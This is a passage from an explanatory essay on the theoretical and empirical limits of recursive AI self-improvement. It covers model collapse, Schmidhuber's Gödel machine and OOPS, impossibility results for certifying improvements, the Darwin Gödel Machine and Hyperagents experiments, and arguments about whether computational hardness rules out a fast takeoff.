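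*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) illustrates the difference between having information and having access to it. Suppose a list of 1,024 entries contains a single 1. The list determines the position of the 1, which is a ten-bit number, but a program that has inspected half of the entries has on average 5.5 of those bits. More computation gives the program more usable information without adding anything to the list.

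### Training a model on its own output

The same paper contains a result that seems to count against self-improvement in language models. Suppose a model produces text with probabilities $Q$, and a successor with probabilities $R$ trains to predict that text. The successor's expected loss is

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R),$$

where $H(Q)$ is the unpredictability of the original model's text and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the original's. Training can't change the first term, and the second is smallest, at zero, when $R = Q$. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy.

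Copies made from finite samples get worse. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each generation draws $N$ samples from the one before and adopts their frequencies as its own probabilities. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, is multiplied on average by $1 - 1/N$ each generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37% of the diversity is left after 1,000 generations and less than 1% after 5,000. Eventually only one output, determined by chance, remains. Neural networks are more complicated, but researchers have observed similar losses in them, known as model collapse.

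Outside data can prevent the decline, even if its share of the training data falls towards zero. If outside data make up 1/2 of the first generation's training data, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, only a thousandth of the original difference between the model and the outside data remains after 999 generations. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the difference never falls below half its original size. For the difference to disappear, the shares have to add up to infinity, and sample sizes have to grow fast enough to keep random fluctuations small. Zenil and colleagues use this result to correct an earlier formulation, in which the share had to stay above some fixed minimum.

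Checking the output changes the result more fundamentally. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. A perfect copy would do the same. But if a proof checker discards the failures before training, the successor learns only from the successes, and a successor that matched them perfectly would solve the problem every time. The checker can be part of the starting program, so the system can improve while staying closed in Mahoney's sense. The rarer the successes, the more computation this takes. If only one attempt in a million works, the system needs about a million attempts for each example it keeps.

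Zenil and colleagues accept all of this. They say that in self-play, theorem proving and the optimisation of measured running time, a system can improve using data it generates almost entirely by itself, because something other than the model determines what counts as success. They also describe frontier systems such as Fable and Astra as no longer purely statistical. Their proof therefore covers a design that the leading developers don't rely on.

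A remaining objection is that an AI that improves across many fields would sometimes have to improve its own tests. If it judged those tests by its own opinion, it might only become more consistent with itself. Proposed ways to avoid this include experiments and independent measurements.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses the strictest possible test, a mathematical proof. One part of its initial code acts in the environment, and the other searches for proofs. The machine also starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the rewards and costs of actions, and whatever its designers know about the environment.

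The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques. Each can suggest a rewrite of the machine's code and try to derive a theorem of the form

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the current code}),$$

where $u$ is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Computing time counts as a cost. When a technique derives such a theorem and there is still time to act on it, the machine makes the switch. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

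Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" in a particular sense. Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove that it would earn more reward than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so the comparison covers everything the searcher would find later. Suppose a rewrite would gain 10 units of reward but delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise soon find a rewrite worth 100. Then keeping the current code would earn more, and a machine with true axioms can't prove otherwise.

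Even with this guarantee, a much better program may exist that the searcher would never find. The guarantee depends on the axioms, and a false axiom about the environment could lead to a valid proof that a harmful rewrite is good.

### What the proofs cost

The machine looks for proof techniques by a form of Levin search, so finding a technique $w$ takes about $1/P(w)$ times as long as running it, where $P(w)$ is the share of search time given to $w$. If a technique is a sequence of 20 instructions, each with 50 possibilities, and the search favors none of them, this factor is about $10^{34}$. With ten instructions, it is about $10^{17}$. Searching for techniques is still better than trying all proofs in order of length, because a short technique can generate a long proof.

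Some useful proofs may be short. Schmidhuber's example is an environment where pressing a lever always brings a reward. A machine that starts with AIXItl, which prepares for a long time without reward, could quickly prove that it should stop preparing and press the lever. It may also be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile, because the machine can show which option is better without calculating the reward of either. It is harder to prove that a new way of learning is worthwhile, because the proof has to cover how the method will perform on tasks the machine hasn't seen.

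Schmidhuber hopes that an early rewrite will speed up the proof searcher and so remove most of the overhead. But the original searcher has to find the proof for that rewrite. If this takes longer than the machine's lifetime, the machine never rewrites itself.

Some of the proofs a program would need don't exist. If its successor also changes itself only when it can prove the change is good, the natural way to show that those changes will be good is to show that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of sufficient strength can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Yampolskiy lists the theorem among the obstacles to self-improvement.

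Legg derives another limit from his theorem. A proof that a predictor can learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity would also prove that the predictor is complex. But a formal system can't prove that any particular string is much more complex than the system itself, for much the same reason that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Ignoring constants, a machine whose axioms take 10,000 bits can therefore never prove that a successor can learn every sequence with complexity up to 20,000 bits, even if the successor can.

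### No perfect test for improvement

A self-improving system could use some other automatic test instead of proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no such test can be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting all of them). In the paper, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The test, called a certifier, takes the current program $p$ and a proposed replacement $q$, and always halts with a decision.

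No certifier can correctly judge every switch from one program to another. Given a current program $p$ with score 0, we can construct a replacement $q$ that contains its own code and a copy of the certifier, and that runs the certifier on the switch from $p$ to $q$. If the certifier accepts, $q$ outputs 0 and is no improvement. If it rejects, $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the certifier is wrong in both cases. The same construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some program scores higher than another.

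Asking only for one good candidate from a list doesn't help, because the list can contain one program that outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 if not, while every other entry is a copy of the current program. Letting the certifier toss coins doesn't help either, if it must be right with probability at least 2/3 on every candidate. A deterministic program could work through all the possible tosses and give the more likely answer, which would make it a perfect certifier.

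The mathematics is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what other programs compute. Moser and colleagues claim no new techniques and say their result doesn't prevent self-improvement. A certifier can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. In their terms, a Gödel machine with true axioms is sound but misses infinitely many improvements.

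### When a learner can stop asking

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes having a correct program from being certain that it is correct. In the paper's model, an agent asks a teacher questions until it can answer every future question alone.

Suppose the rule is the parity of some of the last three binary digits of a number. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, which end in 011, 101 and 110, and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Both the parity of the last two digits and the third digit from the end fit these answers. The third answer gave no new information, because it had to be the sum of the first two modulo 2. Asking about 1 instead of 6 would have identified the rule.

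The agent can be certain because it was told that the rule is a parity over three digits. Lu proves that no program can take the code of arbitrary candidate rules and work out which questions are enough to tell them apart. The proof needs only two candidates. One always answers 0, and the other answers 1 to question $t$ if some given computation has halted within $t$ steps, and 0 otherwise. A list of questions guaranteed to separate these rules whenever they differ would reveal whether the computation ever halts.

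Lu also proves that an agent that rewrites all of its code, including the part that does the rewriting, can't decide any problem that was uncomputable at the start with the same outside resources. A single fixed program could simulate the agent through all its rewrites. The result places no limit on practical improvement. For example, an agent could keep adding answers to a table forever and become faster at more and more questions.

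### What changes with bounded tests

The self-referential candidate stops working if the system sets a time limit. Suppose the system considers 1,000 candidates and runs each for at most a million steps, which takes about a billion steps. If the current program doesn't output 1 within the limit but some candidate does, the system can find such a candidate. A candidate that simulated this whole procedure would run out of time. Moser and colleagues prove that such a search is both sound and complete for the score within the time limit.

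That score can still rise while the score without a time limit falls. Moser and colleagues describe a program that can solve all 100 of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After 50 updates the program scores 50, but the number of tasks it can solve with unlimited time has fallen from 100 to 50. They recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the drop. Whether the drop matters depends on the use, since someone who needs answers within the original limit would prefer the final version.

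### What changes when errors are acceptable

In Lu's experiments, stopping was much easier when some errors were acceptable. In one setting, 99% of questions came from a narrow range and the rest could be anything. A rule that stopped once a statistical test put the error rate below 2% did so in 91% of 600 trials, and the average error was about 0.3%. Within the same limit on learning questions, a rule that waited for certainty stopped in 5% of trials when questions arrived at random. When the agent could choose its questions and knew the structure of the task, it reached certainty every time.

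Errors can add up over many updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a gate that must separate safe changes from unsafe ones. The calculation is the same for separating helpful changes from harmful ones. Suppose a test scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. To let through at most one in a million unsafe changes, the gate must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average, so only about 87 in a million safe changes pass.

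This limit depends heavily on how many unsafe changes the system can tolerate and how far apart the curves are. If it can accept a thousand of every million unsafe changes, about 18,000 of every million safe ones pass. If the curves are five standard deviations apart, about 600,000 pass even with the strict threshold. Averaging 25 independent runs of the test achieves that separation when the overlap comes from random measurement noise, but repeating the test doesn't help when it misses the relevant difference altogether.

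Scrivens avoids the trade-off with narrower proofs. His verifier accepts a change to a network only if the change is too small to push the network's behaviour past a safety margin. If his estimates of the network's sensitivity are right, the verifier accepted about 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Such a proof takes far less computation than the Gödel machine's because it doesn't have to show that the change is an improvement.

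In practice, developers already accept errors. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) also prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that improvement is undecidable in general. They find that current self-rewriting systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use benchmarks or statistical estimates instead of proofs.

### Speed and certainty

| Limit | What it restricts | What removes it |
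|---|---|---|
| A closed program gains at most $O(\log n)$ bits | Information | Outside data or coin tosses |
| Powerful predictors must be complex | Learning every sequence up to a given level | Needing to learn only some sequences |
| A perfect copy is no better than the original | Training on unselected output | Outside data or a reliable check |
| Proof search takes $1/P(w)$ times as long as the technique | Speed, for a machine that waits for proofs | Accepting changes on other evidence |
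| No certifier is both sound and complete | Certainty | Time limits and a finite list of candidates |
| No general way to find a sufficient set of questions | Certainty | Known structure or tolerance for errors |
| Few changes pass a strict gate with a weak test | Speed, for a fixed total risk | Better tests or more tolerance for errors |

Neither Mahoney's bound nor the certifier theorem limits the speed of self-improvement. Mahoney's bound grows slowly with $n$, but $n$ counts versions rather than hours, and a single version can include any amount of computation. The certifier theorem contains no rate, so it would hold whether AI systems doubled their abilities every day or never improved.

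The limits on speed in the table come from the difficulty of getting evidence that a change is an improvement. An AI that changes itself only after proving the change is an improvement may never change, while one that relies on tests has to spend resources running them and will make some mistakes. These mistakes needn't slow it much. If 10 out of every 100 accepted changes are harmful, and each does as much damage as a good change does good, the system still progresses 80% as fast as it would with 100 good changes. This assumes that the damage stays limited. A change that corrupts the test is more serious, because the system then uses that test to judge every later change.

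## How earlier solutions and learned guidance shorten the search

An AI that judges changes by testing them still has to find changes worth testing. Levin search takes about $2^{|p|}$ times as long as the program $p$ it finds takes to run, but a searcher with a better inductive bias (better grounds for trying some programs before others) can avoid most of that overhead.

If a guide proposes programs at random and each proposal is the right one with probability $q$, the first success takes $1/q$ proposals on average. This number replaces $2^{|p|}$.

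Guides usually work piece by piece. Consider a program of 20 instructions, each one of 64 possibilities, which makes 120 bits. The number of trials depends on how often the guide picks the correct next instruction:

| Chance of the correct next instruction | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 1/64 (no guidance) | $10^{36}$ |
| 1/4 | $10^{12}$ |
| 1/2 | $10^{6}$ |
| 9/10 | 8 |

A guide that picks the right step only half the time reduces an infeasible search to one a laptop could do, provided each trial is quick.

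A guide can also prevent the search from ever succeeding if it gives a necessary instruction zero probability. Using unguided search for half of the time removes this danger and at most doubles the search time.

### Rewards along the way

Feedback on partial solutions can help as much as a good guide. Finding a 60-bit solution all at once takes up to $2^{60}$ trials, or about $10^{18}$. If the solution has three 20-bit parts and a check confirms each one as soon as the searcher finds it, each part takes up to $2^{20}$ trials, and all three together take up to about 3 million.

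This works only if useful intermediate steps exist and the searcher can recognise them. If the 60 bits are a cryptographic key, there are no such steps, and the searcher still needs $10^{18}$ trials.

An unreliable check is often good enough. Suppose the checks on the first two parts each pass the right candidate, but also one in 1,024 of the wrong ones. About $2^{10}$ candidates survive the first check, and the searcher must try all $2^{20}$ continuations of each. That takes $2^{30}$ trials and leaves about $2^{20}$ survivors. Trying all the continuations of those takes another $2^{40}$ trials. The total is about $10^{12}$, which is far more than 3 million but only about a millionth of the original number.

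The length of the search depends more on the size of the largest part than on the number of parts. If the parts have 10, 10 and 40 bits, the search takes about $10^{12}$ trials even with a perfect check, and nearly all of them are for the 40-bit part.

### Solomonoff's training sequences

Ray Solomonoff called the difficulty of a single step its conceptual jump size. If a solution takes time $t$ to run and the searcher currently gives it probability $p$, the jump size is $t/p$, which is roughly the time a Levin search needs to find it.

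A machine's computing budget limits how long a program it can find in a single search, but a series of searches can build a much longer one. Suppose a 1,000-bit program breaks down into 25 pieces of 40 bits, and each candidate takes 1,000 steps to test. The 25 searches together take about $3 \times 10^{16}$ steps. A single search for the whole program would take about $10^{304}$ steps.

To keep the jumps small, Solomonoff proposed training sequences, series of problems that a teacher designs to put problem-solving information into the machine. After each success, the machine makes the pieces of the solution easier to reuse. For example, once it has stored a 30-bit routine among about 1,000 others, it can refer to that routine with about 10 bits. Finding a new program made of this routine and 20 more bits then takes $2^{30}$ trials instead of $2^{50}$.

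Part of the work thus moves to the teacher, who has to know which easy problems lead towards the hard one.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee, the *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (OOPS). It solves a series of tasks and permanently stores each successful program. For each new task, it divides its search time in two.

OOPS spends half of its search time on extensions of the most recent successful program. It tests these only on the new task, because an extension can't change how the program solves the earlier ones. The search adds an instruction only when the program runs past the end of its existing code, which never happened on the earlier tasks.

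OOPS spends the other half on fresh programs. If the aim is a single program for all tasks so far, it has to test each one on every earlier task as well. A fresh program can still call the stored programs, or copy and edit them. It can also change the probabilities of its own next instructions, which in effect rewrites the search procedure during the search. If neither half succeeds within the time limit, OOPS doubles the limit and tries again.

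Suppose a program $p$ solves the current tasks in $k$ steps, and the initial instructions and stored programs together give it probability $P(p)$. Schmidhuber proves that OOPS finds a solution within about $8k/P(p)$ steps. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2, which come from splitting the time, doubling the limits, and undoing the changes that failed programs made to memory. On real computers, he expects a total slowdown factor below 100.

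The guarantee is relative to $P(p)$, which may be tiny. OOPS makes nearly the best use of the information it already has, but if none of that information is relevant, it is no faster than Levin search. A growing library also becomes harder to use, because specifying the right item takes more bits.

### The Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short program that calls itself can solve the puzzle for every $n$.

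OOPS started with 71 basic instructions. In a week on a personal computer, it couldn't solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then had it solve a series of easier tasks before the puzzle. For every $n$ up to 30, it had to write $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos. He added two instructions for these tasks.

OOPS solved the first five of these tasks by repeatedly extending one program, which grew clumsier each time. For the sixth, finding a new program that called itself was quicker, and that program solved all 30. The series took about eight hours. Two to three days later, OOPS had found a ten-instruction program that solved the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks.

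The first three of the ten instructions raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier program. With them, the full program had a probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$. Without them, the part that solves the puzzle would have had a probability of $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$. By the $1/q$ rule, the search therefore needs about 10 billion trials instead of 20 trillion. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, reducing it from several years to a few days.

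A thousandfold speed-up is equivalent to about ten bits, and most of the other help came from Schmidhuber. He chose the training tasks, represented the pegs in a convenient way, and raised the probabilities of several instructions by hand. He calculates that the solution would have had a probability of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ if he had kept only the seven instructions it needs, which is about 13,000 times higher than the probability OOPS reached through learning.

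OOPS doesn't invent easier tasks for itself, and Schmidhuber warns that a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than the final task alone. He also estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running as fast as physics allows, might within a minute solve a new problem that needs 200 additional bits of program and $10^{20}$ steps of running time, but would fail for centuries if the problem needed 300 additional bits. Even extreme hardware therefore adds little to the number of additional bits a system can find in one search, so a self-improving system that runs out of intermediate tasks can't compensate with faster hardware.

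### A model with logarithmic search time

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models a system in which each program generates a candidate to replace it. There are $n$ programs, one of which is the target, and each has fixed probabilities of generating the others. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the target. The system runs its current program and switches to the newly generated one if that one has a lower score.

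Wang's example has four programs ($n = 4$). One of them generates each of the four with equal probability, so on its own it would need four attempts on average to produce the target program. Another generates the target three times out of four. If the system starts with the first program and switches to the second as soon as the first generates it, the average falls to 2⅔ attempts.

In simulations of the model with up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) randomly generated programs, the number of steps grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling added a roughly constant number of steps. Blind search through a million programs, by comparison, takes about a million attempts.

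Self-improvement is this fast in the model because the score always indicates whether a new program is closer to the target. Wang computes all the scores in advance, and concedes that this takes longer than trying every program. The logarithmic growth is also a simulation result, not a theorem. The model shows how fast self-improvement could be with perfect knowledge of which programs are good improvers, but not how a real system could get that knowledge.

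### Kosoy's metacognitive agents

A general theory of learned guidance also has to specify the guide's prior. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a dilemma in choosing one. A prior that covers all programs within some time limit, such as a speed prior, can describe a complicated world but is usually intractable. Some narrower priors let an agent act almost optimally in polynomial time, for instance when the world has few states and no action is irreversible, but they are too limited to describe the real world and usually don't favour simple explanations. If actions can be irreversible, finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard, even when the prior contains only a few deterministic hypotheses.

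As a solution, Kosoy proposes an agent that learns about computations much as it learns about the outside world. This metacognitive agent can run programs of its choice on a computer. It doesn't know in advance what a program will output, so it forms hypotheses and revises them as results come in. If the agent's best plan depends on a calculation that would take a century, it may notice a pattern in smaller versions of the calculation and act on that.

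Kosoy measures such an agent's regret against what it could achieve if it knew the regularities in its hypotheses, including regularities in what programs output. An agent that never used the computer would be too low a standard, because running programs can lead to better decisions, while matching an agent that already knew every program's output would be infeasible.

Her definition of recursive metalearning builds on this. Each hypothesis comes with a prior over more specific hypotheses, which can guide further learning. A program may describe such a hypothesis even though the agent hasn't worked out what the program computes. For every such program, the agent must be able to consider the claim that whatever belief the program describes is true. The claim may be only moderately more complex than the program, for example polynomially. The agent must also have a good regret bound for all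 its hypotheses, including these claims.

Suppose a short program describes a good guide to some field, such as a rule for predicting which proof methods will work. The regret bound would limit how much the agent loses before it does about as well as someone who knew the guide from the start, and this limit would depend on the guide's complexity. The agent could then use the guide to learn more, and might find better guides in the same way.

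Kosoy hasn't proved that any agent with a rich set of hypotheses and a feasible amount of computing meets this definition. She has sketched a simplified model and thinks it probably has an efficient algorithm. The password example from her agenda also shows a limit on what any such bound can guarantee, since an agent may need $2^n$ trials to learn an $n$-bit secret.

A related conjecture is that there are always more patterns to find in mathematics. For any true hypothesis about what programs output, there would be a more specific true one that the agent couldn't reach just by adding a finite list of facts to the first. Kosoy considers this very probable but hasn't proved it. If it's true, an agent that studied programs would always have more to learn, though perhaps none of it would make the agent more capable in practice.

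Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, deals with a similar problem. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proofs, and adjusts them as proofs arrive. If the probabilities are treated as market prices, no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This guarantee holds in the long run, but there is no useful limit on how long any particular pattern takes to learn, and the known algorithm is far too slow to run. Kosoy wants a bound on how much an efficient agent loses while it learns, and her agent also decides which programs to run. To keep learning tractable, she requires only weak consistency among its beliefs about programs.

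### Language models as guides

Since 2025, the most successful guides for program search have been language models trained on vast amounts of human-written code. The model generates a change, and the search program keeps or discards it based on test results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with its own code, without the proofs that Schmidhuber required of the original Gödel machine. It starts from a single coding agent, a simple Python program built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the copy on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. Every copy that can still edit code goes into the archive.

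A run consists of 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the run took about two weeks, and the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Blind search would need $2^{800}$ trials to find 100 bytes of code, and a new feature is far longer than that. This search used only 80 trials, so the language model supplied nearly all the necessary information. The archive also helped, because some of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents. A system that always continued from its latest version did worse.

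AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in the same year, is a general system for finding better algorithms. Gemini models propose edits to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and a database keeps promising programs for further editing. Thousands of proposals can be enough, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, used millions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. It also made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%.

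The survey by Chen and colleagues cites AlphaEvolve as an example of discoveries that feed back into AI development. The feedback in this case was small. It made training the next model 1% faster, but faster training alone doesn't make that model better at finding the next saving.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the system edit its method of improvement as well. In the original, a fixed procedure turned test results into instructions for the next change. The new system combines the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes in one program, and it can rewrite both. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which earlier versions to modify stay fixed.

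On Polyglot, the new system rose from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 rounds, about the same improvement as the original. Its advantage appeared in other fields. In 100 rounds, its accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing human-designed reviewer program. Part of that gain came from fixing the format of the answers, since the first agent scored 0 because it didn't use the required one. On a robotics task, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the part that proposes changes stayed frozen, the final scores were 0 on paper prediction and 0.213 on the robotics task.

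### Did the improver improve?

Higher scores show that the systems got better, but recursive self-improvement also requires the improved systems to be better at making further improvements. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) formalizes this requirement. Over several generations, each successor must achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a greater one with the same resources.

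Selection alone can make a system's best measured score rise, even if the system doesn't improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that if a system tries 99 changes that make no difference, and the measurement errors are independent, it still accepts about four of them on average. Its best score ends up about 2.5 standard deviations above its first. With 60 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, that is a spurious gain of about 16 percentage points.

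The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench is larger than that, and other evidence also suggests that its agents really improved. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of Polyglot problems, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench problems and the best one 59.5%.

It's harder to tell whether the agents became better improvers. When the original agent made all the changes, progress slowed after the early rounds, which suggests that letting the improver change was useful. But the improver and the program it works on change together, and a later program may be easier or harder to improve. A clean test would give an early and a late improver the same starting program and budget, then compare what they produce.

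The audit by Chen and colleagues, which covered papers up to 17 October 2026, found 26 studies that described their system as recursive self-improvement and claimed a better improver. Only four ran this test. In one, on a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In another, on the older system STOP, the improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with weaker models. For a further system, AIDE², the result was 0.780 with a discovered improver and 0.782 with one that people had designed, which its developers called inconclusive.

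In a related test in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues took systems evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their improvers, and gave each 50 rounds to produce programs that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver typically achieved no gain, while the evolved ones achieved a large gain. The audit doesn't count this as a clean test, because the task-solving part moved to the new field along with the improver. However, the November 2026 version of the paper attributes nearly all of the benefit to the improver, based on a further experiment.

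This is good evidence that an improver can get better and that some of what it learns, in this case keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance, carries over to another field. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. That would require the gains from successive improvers not to shrink over many generations, which neither their experiments nor the four clean tests show.

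Some newer systems select agents for their ability to improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores agents by the performance of their descendants. Wang's model uses a similar score, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate its score from experiments. Good estimates take many tests, because the system has to test enough descendants of each agent to judge it.

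### What guidance costs

No guide can shorten every search. Suppose there are $N$ possible solutions, all equally likely, and the guide proposes each one with some probability $q$. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average is at most $1/N$. The expected number of trials to find a given solution is $1/q$, and by the inequality between arithmetic and harmonic means, the average of $1/q$ over all solutions is at least $N$. The guide therefore takes at least as many trials on average as uniform random guessing. If it gives some solutions a probability above $1/N$, it must give others less, so it helps only if it favours the likely solutions.

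Schmidhuber replies to this kind of argument that real problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Teachers choose related tasks, and engineers usually try to beat the best existing design. This is a good reason to expect guidance to help with much of AI research. But it doesn't show how far the resemblance between tasks extends, and self-improving systems often do worse on unfamiliar tasks. According to the audit, the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks that guided its evolution, but by only 10 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. In another experiment, a version of the system RRSI reached 92.8 on its development tasks, while its average on unfamiliar tasks stayed within a point of its starting value.

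Extracting the shared information that Achille and Soatto's theorem describes also takes computation. Suppose training a guide takes $10^{25}$ operations and testing one candidate takes $10^9$. If the guide reduces a 60-bit search to a million trials, it saves about $10^{27}$ operations on the first problem, which is more than its training took. If it reduces a 20-bit search to a thousand trials, it saves about $10^{15}$ operations per problem, so the savings match the training computation only after ten billion problems.

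In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, most of the work of producing the guide happened outside the experiment. Human programmers wrote the code that the language models learned from, and AI companies paid for the training. Both systems then improved the program around a frozen model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future versions could also rewrite the model's training, but they left this out because training takes so much computation. A system that did this would have to train a new guide each time, so 80 trials could require 80 training runs.

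## The argument that computational difficulty prevents a fast takeoff

How far guidance can shorten the search for better AI depends on facts about AI research that nobody has established. Some sceptics think they can rule out a fast takeoff without those facts, using the theory of computationally hard problems. They argue that designing a more capable mind is such a problem, and that its difficulty rises faster than the designer's ability.

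### McDermott's theorem

Chalmers argued that people who reach human-level AI will soon go beyond it if they built it by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, replied that no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense exist unless P = NP.

The theorem depends on McDermott's demanding formal definition, in which each step of the method produces a new program. The program from step $n$ must solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class such as 3-SAT, and that size grows as a polynomial in $n$. (A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything else in NP.) Suppose such a method existed and each step took only polynomial time. We could then solve a 3-SAT formula of any size in polynomial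 time by running the method until its programs handled that size and then running the latest one, so P would equal NP.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon agree that P probably differs from NP, but they reply that an intelligence explosion doesn't need a method that solves every 3-SAT formula quickly. People have no such method either, and a program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms them. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott agreed with this reply. The reply doesn't address McDermott's separate doubt about whether any existing method extends far enough.

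Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a similar remark by Aaronson, that the P versus NP question "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". Aaronson writes that robots would only need imperfect heuristics to defeat humanity, provided they were better than the imperfect ones people got from evolution.

McDermott also objected that a series of improvements can approach a limit if each is much smaller than the last. Chalmers answers that his definitions exclude such a series because they require every step to be at least some fixed size. He needs an extendible method only for the first short step beyond human level. The later steps depend on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. His reply answers the formal objection but leaves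 open whether steps of that size remain possible. Chalmers grants that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regrets that none of the commentators on his article focused on it.

### Naam's square law

The novelist Ramez Naam questioned something close to that thesis in two essays in early 2014. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* starts from computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods for modeling a molecule of size $N$ take time that scales as $N^2$. If designing intelligence also scales as $N^2$, he argues, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

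The figure of 70% comes from a square root. Suppose a team of capability 1 does one unit of work in the time available, and this is just enough to design an AI of capability 1. An AI of capability 2 does two units in the same time. Since the work needed grows as the square of the new AI's capability, two units are enough to design an AI of capability $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.

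But in Naam's example the team has already built an AI of capability 2, which takes four units of work. If the team can do four units in the time available, the AI can do eight and design a successor of capability $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83, which is 141% of its own capability. Gwern adds that an AI could always "design" an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

The second essay, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, correctly starts with an entity of intelligence 1 that can create one of intelligence 2. A reader, Paul Baumbart, had worked out what follows under various assumptions about difficulty, and Naam concludes that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. Under the square law, if every AI has the same time to design its successor from scratch, capability goes from 1 to 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and approaches 4 without reaching it.

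This ceiling depends on the assumption that each AI starts "from scratch". Suppose instead that each AI starts from its own design and has to do only the additional work. Going from capability 1 to 2 then takes 4 − 1 = 3 units of work. An AI of capability 2 can do twice as much, or six units, and reach $\sqrt{4+6}$, or about 3.16. The next levels are 4.41 and 5.72, and capability keeps growing without limit, though by a smaller percentage at each step.

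Gwern also rejects Naam's standard of "escape velocity". Good's argument doesn't require intelligence to increase forever, only to end up far above the human level. Even if each increase takes more computation than the last, an AI that can obtain more computation needn't slow down.

### Hard problems in practice

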